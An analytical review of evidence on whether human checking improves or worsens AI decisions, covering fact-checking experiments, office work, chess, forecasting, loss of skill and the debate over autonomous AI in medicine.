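People did worse than a confident AI mainly because they were too sure of their own findings. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues modelled how participants combined their own evidence with the AI's, and calculated that removing the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight participants gave to the AI's evidence would raise it by only 0.1.

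The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment seemed to have the opposite problem, since they gave the AI too little weight but didn't overrate their own evidence. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. This is only a hypothesis, because the experiments also differed in task, AI and method of analysis.

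### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol

The same researchers then calculated, without new participants, an estimate of what people would add to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from 2026, with access to web search. A better AI gives more probabilities near 0% or 100% and fewer near 50%. If people respond to any given probability as they did in 2024, V(x) stays the same and only the mix of probabilities changes. The researchers had Sol rate 5,000 of the statements and averaged V(x) over its ratings.

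| Calculated result (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, correct | 73.3 | 86.4 |
| People shown the AI's probability, correct | 74.1 | 83.0 |
| Selective automation, correct | 75.7 | 86.7 |
| Share of cases sent to people | 45.5 | 13.9 |

Selective automation is 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone with GPT-4o, but only 0.4 points more accurate with Sol. In every 1,000 statements, people working with GPT-4o would receive 455 and add about 23 correct answers. With Sol, they would receive 139 and add about four. On most of those 139, people are only slightly more accurate than Sol.

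The change is larger if a person decides every case, as a doctor usually does. By this calculation, people would slightly raise GPT-4o's accuracy but lower Sol's by 3.4 points. The gain over GPT-4o is uncertain, because participants in the second stage scored one point below it, but the direction of the change is clear.

There is some reason to trust the method, because estimates of V(x) from the first stage predicted the accuracy of every arrangement in the second to within 1.6 points. But those tests all used the same AI and varied only what people learned from it. People might respond differently to a probability of 70% if they knew it came from a much better model, and the statements that remain difficult for Sol may be harder for people too.

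Errors in the database also affect the result. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Sol's true error rate may therefore be closer to 5% than 14%, which would leave people even less to correct. But the participants were members of the public, and professional fact-checkers might add more.

### Office work with 13 models

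*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment with successive language models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a report or analysing a test of two products. Each participant was randomly assigned one of 13 models or none. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. For tasks that needed no outside software, they also graded what each model produced alone.

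On those tasks, people averaged 3.5 without AI and 4.3 with it. When the models worked alone, their grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, from around 3.5 for the weakest to above 6 for the strongest. But people using the models averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. People therefore raised the grade of the weakest models' work by almost a point and lowered the grade of the strongest models' work by more than a point and a half.

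Better models did make people faster, with each year of model progress cutting the time per task by about 8%. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable piece of work and another $15 if it scored at least 5, so those with the strongest models would usually have earned more by handing in the model's answer unchanged.

The line may not be flat, because the experiment spread participants over 13 models and could have missed a modest upward trend. Participants also wrote their own prompts, as in the 2024 trial of diagnosis, so they may have seen worse answers than the ones the graders scored. But a gap of more than a point and a half is too large to dismiss.

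### Chess from 1998

Chess has the longest history of human-computer teams. In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, met Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. He concluded that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. No computer played alone, so the match can't show whether either man helped his computer play better than it would have by itself.

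Freestyle tournaments, which began online in 2005, came closer to that test because people, computers and any combination of the two could enter. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first with ordinary PCs, finishing ahead of teams that included grandmasters and Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer. Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to their skill at directing several programs and choosing which positions to examine more deeply. At that time, people far weaker than the best programs could still improve the programs' play.

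By the 2010s the advantage was smaller. In a 2014 freestyle event, human-computer teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. These totals depend partly on how many games each group played, so they don't prove that the teams were better, although they are often quoted as proof. In the same year Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost a four-game match to the program Stockfish 3–1. In two of the games he could consult Rybka, a program several years older, but he won neither. His input therefore couldn't make up for a few years of progress in software, although the match doesn't show whether he could have improved on Stockfish itself.

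In a 2017 freestyle chess tournament, a program playing alone came first and the best human-computer team came third. One tournament is weak evidence, and few have followed it, so game results don't show exactly when human help stopped adding strength. At normal playing speeds, it had probably stopped by 2017. When a program is far stronger than any human, there are very few moves on which the human is right and the program is wrong, and the human has little time to find them.

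People still disagree about whether human input helps in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use programs. Many players say a person still helps by choosing the opening and directing weeks of analysis towards positions that programs misjudge. Sceptics reply that better hardware, more patience or an opponent's mistake could explain the few remaining wins.

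The results can't settle this, because both players have programs and nearly all games at the top level are draws. If 98 of 100 games are drawn and the more skilful player wins the other two, that player scores 51%. This is a lead of only about 7 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. A real human contribution could therefore hardly show in the results. A fairer test would be to enter programs without human operators and give them the same hardware and time.

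### Professional forecasters and bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI bots since 2024. It combines the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median. To avoid favouring bots that were merely lucky, it picks the bot team using questions that the professionals don't answer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score against the professionals in each season, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

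| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% probability, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%. The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The 95% interval for the spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could still have had a moderate lead.

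Individual professionals kept an advantage for longer. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. The questions and bots change each season, so better AI may not account for all of the change, but a shift from −20 to nearly zero is hard to explain without it.

A second comparison has a weaker human benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating. The objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges that the comparison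 gets less reliable over time. But the objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, where professionals and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

### Mixed forecasts

None of these comparisons tested people and AI together. Studies that tested the combination found mixed results, which depended partly on whether people or AI performed better alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the consensus of prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but combining the two was more accurate than the consensus alone. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared how well markets of people, AI agents, or both predicted whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the research. The mixed market was the most accurate in one field, but people alone were the most accurate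 in others.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested a case where the AI was clearly stronger. People and language models predicted how 30 technology projects on Kickstarter would rank by money raised, while fundraising was still under way. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best human's. Combining the two rankings gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. The researchers combined them afterwards with simple rules, so this doesn't show what the person and the model could have achieved by discussing the projects. With only 30 projects, the difference between 0.67 and 0.74 could be due to chance.

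*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people consulted a model while forecasting. The score is a squared error multiplied by 100, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 25. People without AI averaged 14.7, and the four models alone averaged 5.5. The 42 people with a model averaged about 13.6, hardly better than people without one.

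Ming divided these 42 into three groups by how they worked. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 10.4. Nine who used it to confirm their first guess scored 31.7, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The other nine, who questioned the model and explored what it might have missed, scored 3.8, compared with 4.6 for the best models alone. They also rated higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. These may be people who can still improve on an AI, but the group is tiny and Ming defined it afterwards. The group's lead over the models' average was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

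Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces error only slightly if their errors are highly correlated. If the correlation is ρ, averaging multiplies the squared error by (1 + ρ)/2. Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between people and GPT-5 models on future events, at which averaging reduces the squared error by only 2%. That may still be a useful share of the error a forecaster can reduce, because much of the remaining error comes from events that nobody could have predicted.

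### When people misjudge a better AI

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a mathematical model that could explain why people doing office work don't always benefit when AI improves. In the model, a worker with limited time can either put more effort into each project, making it more likely to succeed, or complete more projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises total output, because the worker can safely spend less time on each project and do more of them.

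In a hypothetical example, a worker has 40 hours a week to check projects done by an AI. A thorough check takes five hours and fixes all the AI's errors, so the worker completes eight correct projects. A quick look takes four hours and fixes none, so the worker completes ten projects, but only the ones the AI got right are correct. Quick looks produce more correct projects only if the AI is right more than 80% of the time, so a worker who misjudges the AI's accuracy can choose the worse option.

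- With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the worker checks everything and produces eight correct projects.
- A better AI is right 75% of the time, but the worker believes it is right 90% of the time and stops checking. Output falls to 7.5 correct projects.
- A third AI is right 90% of the time, but the worker believes it is right only 75% of the time and keeps checking. Output stays at eight, when it could have been nine.

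Qi and Wang find the same asymmetry in their general model. If workers overrate the AI, output can fall as the AI improves, while underrating it only slows the gains. They suggest correcting workers' beliefs or making workers bear part of the AI's cost to discourage them from using it too widely.

The model explains how a team can waste an improvement, but it doesn't explain all of Merali's results. It assumes that extra effort always helps, so a worker never makes a good draft worse, but Merali's participants apparently did. The overconfidence that Agarwal and colleagues found could explain this, because someone who overrates their own judgement will replace good answers as well as bad ones.

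### Loss of skill

People's own abilities may also decline if they rely on AI, which would make their contribution shrink faster. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Margondai and colleagues report that before clinics introduced an AI that points out possible growths, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without the AI.

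The drop is about a fifth of the original rate, which is large if it reflects a loss of skill. But the study compared different patients before and after, and the two groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. It covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though a real loss of skill should have affected those too. The study justifies further investigation but doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

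Studies of other technologies have found mixed effects on users' skills. Research on pilots found that automation left their manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation and diagnose a failure. Reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. One possible difference between calculators and language models is that a calculator takes over only the arithmetic, while a language model can also take over the reasoning. Margondai and colleagues treat this as an open question.

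The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol assumes that people can still check statements as well as they did in 2024. If years of relying on AI made them worse at it, V(x) would fall, and the remaining 0.4-point gain might disappear.

### Rare and costly errors

The shrinking gains described so far are averages, and a person who lowers average accuracy can still be worth including. In the Kickstarter study, a group of 346 managers ranked the projects poorly overall, with a correlation of 0.19, but the five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five actual winners. The best individual expert had a correlation of 0.45, but that expert's five highest-ranked projects raised only 50% as much as the winners. One project accounted for about 41% of the money that the top five raised, so a single mistake could explain the difference.

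The same applies to a person who reviews an AI's decisions. Suppose an AI gets 980 of 1,000 cases right, and one of its 20 errors is severe. A reviewer corrects five minor errors, changes 15 right answers to wrong ones and has a 50% chance of catching the severe error. Average accuracy falls by about one percentage point. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, the reviewer is still worth having if the severe error is more than 20 times as harmful as a minor one.

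However, this value can shrink. If a better AI makes a severe error only once in 10,000 cases and the reviewer otherwise performs the same, a severe error must be more than 200 times as harmful as an ordinary one for the review to be worthwhile. In some fields, such as medicine or aviation, severe errors may well be that harmful.

Some of the evidence in this section already takes severe errors into account. One blunder can lose a game of chess, and Metaculus's scoring penalises a confident wrong forecast far more than a cautious one. In spring 2026, the professionals did better on 64% of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. There was no sign that people were avoiding severe errors that the bots kept making. But the fact-checking experiment counts every statement equally, so it can't show whether people would have caught the most damaging falsehoods.

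The argument for keeping a reviewer also depends on the reviewer noticing severe errors, which may get harder as errors become rarer. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made much larger mistakes when the AI was badly wrong, and the pilots lost skills that people need when automation fails. Qi and Wang also cite a 2025 analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which found that a more reliable AI can make it harder to pay people to stay attentive. For example, if an AI makes one severe error in 10,000 cases, a reviewer who approves everything will look almost perfect for months.

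Airport security has a similar problem, because screeners almost never see a real weapon. Some airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. An organisation could likewise plant severe errors among the AI's answers to learn how often its reviewers catch them, without waiting for a real one.

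## The dispute over removing doctors from AI decisions

If people usually make an AI's answers worse when they check an AI that is better than they are, hospitals might do better without the checking. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argue this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. They challenge the American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians, which both want AI to keep a supporting role. They also respond to the physician Robert Wachter, whose book *A Giant Leap* predicts that doctors using AI will provide the best care and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class".

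### The argument for AI alone

Emanuel and colleagues reason as follows:

1. Generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors may lose skills by relying on it.
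3. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
4. A doctor who checks the AI's work on these tasks is therefore likely to make care worse.

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* quotes a prediction that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". AI already does eye screening and a few other narrow tasks without a clinician's review, so only the "many" in that prediction is bold.

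Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several of the authors' caveats. Most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. A few recent studies found that doctors did as well as AI or better, for example at diagnosing an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. And robots can't yet perform surgery, deliver babies or do colonoscopies by themselves.

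Two of the four authors, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, have a financial stake in the dispute. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports that Vinod, a venture capitalist, was an early investor in OpenAI and that Neal runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. Vinod has also invested in Curai. Several of the studies the four cite tested OpenAI's models. The other two authors, Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, work at the University of Pennsylvania. The AMA also has an interest in the dispute, since it represents the doctors whose work is in question.

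### AI against doctors in simulated cases

The most striking support for the claim that AI outperforms doctors comes from MAI-DxO, the Microsoft system that works through a diagnosis step by step. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which they turned into interactive cases. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to one diagnosis.

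A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for. If either orders a test the patient never had, the model invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful tests, and one checks for mistakes. With OpenAI's o3 model, the 2025 version was right in 79.9% of cases, at an estimated cost of $2,397 per case. Without the panel, o3 was right in 78.6% of cases, at $7,850 per case. In this configuration, the panel mostly saved money and added little accuracy.

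The doctors in the 2025 study had a median of 12 years' experience but were right only 20% of the time. They worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which doctors would normally use when facing a baffling case. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* in October 2026, includes a fairer comparison. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. Even the doctors with references worked alone, and Microsoft didn't test the teams of specialists that often handle such cases in hospitals.

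In June 2026, Jacob Kather and colleagues in Germany presented MIRA in *Nature*, an AI agent that takes on more of a doctor's job. Topol (2026), in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, sees MIRA as a move from helping with diagnosis to managing a patient's whole care. MIRA worked in a simulated hospital record system on 574 past emergency cases covering eight diagnoses. Ten doctors provided a comparison on 311 cases.

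*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists the doctors' specialties as internal medicine, radiology, and cancer and blood diseases, so they may have had less practice with emergencies than doctors who usually treat them. The simulation also built its patient conversations from discharge summaries. Doctors write these at the end of a hospital stay, when they usually know the diagnosis, so the summaries may leave out false leads that would have confused both MIRA and the doctors.

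In the third study, published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center ran six experiments with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before answering. In one, o1 and doctors gave second opinions on 76 real patients from an emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient for whom the model correctly suggested, based on the patient's records, that lupus had inflamed the heart. The experiment used only text, so it left out scans and anything a doctor could learn by examining the patient.

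| AI and task | Doctors (%) | AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, published puzzles, doctors without references | 22 | 83 |
| MAI-DxO, published puzzles, doctors with references | 36 | 83 |
| MAI-DxO, more typical emergency cases | 47 | 80 |
| MIRA, diagnosis in emergency cases | 78 | 88 |
| MIRA, relevant procedures requested | 38 | 54 |
| o1, treatment decisions | 34 | 89 |
| o1, diagnostic reasoning | 74 | 97 |
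| o1, second opinions on emergency patients at triage | 55 | 67 |

AI's diagnostic lead is widest on the published puzzles and much narrower on emergency cases. On the 76 real patients, the difference between 55% and 67% is nine patients, which could be due to chance. But MIRA and the April study used models from 2024, and current ones are considerably stronger. There is good evidence that AI can outperform individual doctors on a written or simulated case, though the size of its lead depends heavily on the cases and on what help the doctors have.

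None of these studies tested doctors working with the AI. MAI-DxO scored 83% on the puzzles, and doctors with references scored 36%. Doctors who saw the system's diagnosis but always kept their own would still score 36%. If their errors were independent of the system's and they always recognised the right answer, they would correct 36% of its mistakes and the team would score about 89%. The two published scores don't show where between 36% and 89% a real team would score, so they can't show that a doctor would make MAI-DxO's diagnoses less accurate.

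### Does a doctor's check make a better AI worse?

Emanuel and colleagues base that claim mainly on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which teams did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI when the AI alone outperformed the humans alone. The meta-analysis supports a general tendency, but only some of its experiments were medical. Emanuel and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone. This finding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it would also hold if the teams had only matched the AI.

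The tendency also has exceptions. The formula described earlier, which combined a doctor's diagnoses with those of a more accurate language model, did better than the model alone. The evidence is therefore stronger against the common practice of letting doctors see and replace the AI's answer than against using their judgement at all.

Emanuel told Southwick that the problem gets worse as AI improves. He argued that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one. Such an AI would make about ten errors in 10,000 cases. A doctor who corrected all ten but wrongly changed 0.2% of the right answers would leave about 20 errors, twice as many as the AI alone.

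His reasoning is sound, but it depends on an accuracy that AI has not reached in these studies. An AI that is right 83% of the time makes 1,700 errors in 10,000 cases. A doctor who wrongly changed 0.2% of its right answers would add about 17 errors, and could offset them by fixing just 1% of the AI's errors. Real doctors reject right answers much more often than that, so whether a doctor improves the results has to be measured for each AI and each task.

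Emanuel and Baker-Butler give their most relevant medical evidence in a reply to Wachter, which Wachter (2026) published on his own site in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They cite a study of 461 real patient visits by Zeltzer and colleagues. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made a separate recommendation. The doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's.

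Unlike the simulations, this study had the AI gather the facts itself and compared AI alone with doctors who could use it. But doctors who had access to the AI's advice may not have read it. The study also compared recommendations, and a doctor saw every patient, so it can't show how patients would have fared if the AI had treated them alone.

Even if doctors lower the AI's accuracy now, the loss may not last. Emanuel and colleagues blame it partly on algorithm aversion, which people can get over. The American radiologists who worked with an AI for detecting lung clots rejected far fewer of its flags after the first year. If doctors learn to accept nearly everything a better AI recommends, their review will do less harm, but paying for it will also be harder to justify.

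### Simulated patients and real ones

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians have to stay in the loop and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. This is mostly an appeal to intuition. He makes a stronger objection in an interview with *Wired*, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). He points out that some of the studies in the essay were only simulations and that some contradict its conclusion. Eric Topol similarly calls the case for AI's superiority unproven, because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine.

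Emanuel accepts that AI needs more testing with real patients. He told Southwick that such studies are rare because nobody has settled who would regulate autonomous AI, who would be liable for its mistakes and who would pay for it. He replied to Whyte that the essay forecasts the situation in four years, when AI will be much better. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it isn't evidence that patients do better when no doctor checks the AI.

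Whyte and Wachter both cite the Oxford study of people using chatbots, in which language models did far worse when members of the public described a case than when the models had the full text. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants were describing someone else's illness from a written scenario, so they could turn the worst headache of a person's life into a "bad headache". They say a real patient would not make that mistake.

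They have a point, and the study's figures also support their case. More than half of the loss occurred because users left a relevant condition out of their final answer after a model had mentioned it. An AI that made the decision itself would avoid that loss. But real patients can also omit a symptom because they don't realise it matters, so the AI would still have to ask the right questions.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that AI already does this better than doctors. When Google's AMIE interviewed actors playing patients, specialists rated how it drew out the patient's complaint favourably in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for doctors. For asking about medication, the figures were 68% and 45%. However, the doctors had to type in a chat window, which was unfamiliar to them and probably lowered their ratings. An actor who has learned a case may also be easier to interview than someone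 who is ill and frightened.

Wachter expects doctors to lose this advantage eventually, as AI learns to extract an accurate picture from a messy case. He also agrees that doctors may sometimes hinder AI once the facts are in order. His main disagreement with the essay is about the rest of a doctor's work.

### What else a doctor contributes

Wachter compares the doctor to a hotel doorman. A hotel that installs an automatic door may notice only afterwards that the doorman also greeted guests, called taxis and kept out intruders. Wachter argues that doctors likewise do much more in a visit than diagnose and choose treatments, and that patients will continue to value this as AI improves. If he is right, doctors with AI could provide the best care even if their decisions are slightly less accurate than those of the AI alone.

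Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They write that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs unsuitable for their age. These figures show much room for improvement, but they cover doctors in ordinary practice, so they don't measure how many of those mistakes a doctor with a good AI would still make, or how many new ones an AI would make alone.

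The two sides may also be closer than the analogy suggests. A clinic could let the AI choose a drug dose and have a doctor or nurse explain it, discuss the patient's worries and notice if something seems wrong. This would keep most of what Wachter values without requiring a doctor to approve each dose. The arrangement would fail if the human contribution can't be separated from the decision, for example because discussing a patient's fears reveals that the proposed treatment is unsuitable.

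Ranji's response to the essay, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, argues that most studies of medical AI measure steps in care, such as asking the right questions or choosing the right test, and that improving those steps doesn't always improve patients' health. Hospitals have learned this from decades of measuring steps such as whether doctors follow a guideline. In the Kenyan trial, which he gives as an example, a language model improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans but did not significantly change how often treatment failed.

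The example supports his general point but provides little evidence about AI working alone, because clinicians made every decision in that trial. Reviewers thought most of the clinicians' responses to the model's serious warnings were unjustified, so Emanuel could use the same trial to argue that the clinicians kept the model from helping more.

### Rare and dangerous mistakes

A doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if the doctor prevents enough severe errors. Such errors aren't necessarily rare. *First, do NOHARM* tested 31 language models on requests for specialist advice and found that their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model.

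It is less certain that doctors would catch such errors. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an error that researchers planted in the Pakistani trial of automation bias. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease. The AI suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited a muscle test result that was not in the case file.

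A human check seems most valuable for mistakes like the invented test, which a careful reader could have spotted. But the planted errors in that trial still misled doctors, despite their training. To know whether a check is worthwhile, a hospital needs to count both the severe errors that doctors prevent and those they add.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doctors also cause serious harm. This is true, but it doesn't establish whether doctors alone, AI alone or the two together cause the least harm. Emanuel also concedes that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. This could delay the use of autonomous AI even if the technology would save lives overall.

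### A trial with three groups

Much of this dispute is about facts that a trial could establish. The trial would randomly assign patients to a doctor without AI, a doctor with AI, or AI alone. It would test whether AI can get an accurate history from real patients, whether a doctor's review improves or worsens patients' health, how often each arrangement causes severe harm, and whether patients follow advice that comes only from an AI. In both AI groups, the AI would gather the facts itself rather than work from a case that a doctor had already organized.

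High blood pressure would be a good condition to test first because it is common, its treatment often consists of adjusting doses, and blood pressure is easy to measure and closely linked to strokes and heart attacks. If blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial with about 400 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 3 points.

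For severe harm, the trial would need far more patients, about 47,000 per group, to have the same chance of detecting a drop from one case in 1,000 to one in 2,000. This would be expensive but possible, since the Swedish mammography trial had about 53,000 women in each of its two groups.

Patients in the AI-alone group would need access to a doctor in an emergency. But if doctors approved every decision, the group would become another human-AI team. Researchers could set rules in advance for when a doctor may step in, and report how often doctors do. A fourth group could test selective automation, which did best in the fact-checking experiment. The essay omits this option when it contrasts AI alone with a doctor who corrects the AI.

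In its next study, Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess interact with MAI-DxO and to compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent ones. This would show whether MAI-DxO still outperforms doctors when the patients are real. Unless the study also includes doctors who use the system, it won't show whether they do better or worse than MAI-DxO alone.

### Who answers for the decision

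*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that, however accurate AI becomes, a human must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the result. A trial showing better outcomes from AI alone would not refute this view, because it is about responsibility. But a doctor could be accountable for a system without approving each of its decisions, much as a hospital's medical director answers for care that others provide.

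Some legislators have considered giving the responsibility to companies instead. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group whose founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the technology company Palantir. The bill would let states license companies whose AI can diagnose and prescribe without a human reviewing each case. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa this year.

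Under the bill, a company would first receive a two-year provisional licence. If the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive that licence based on its own sworn statement. To get a full licence, its AI would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Because the bill compares the AI only with a human, an AI could meet that standard and still provide worse care than a doctor using the same AI.
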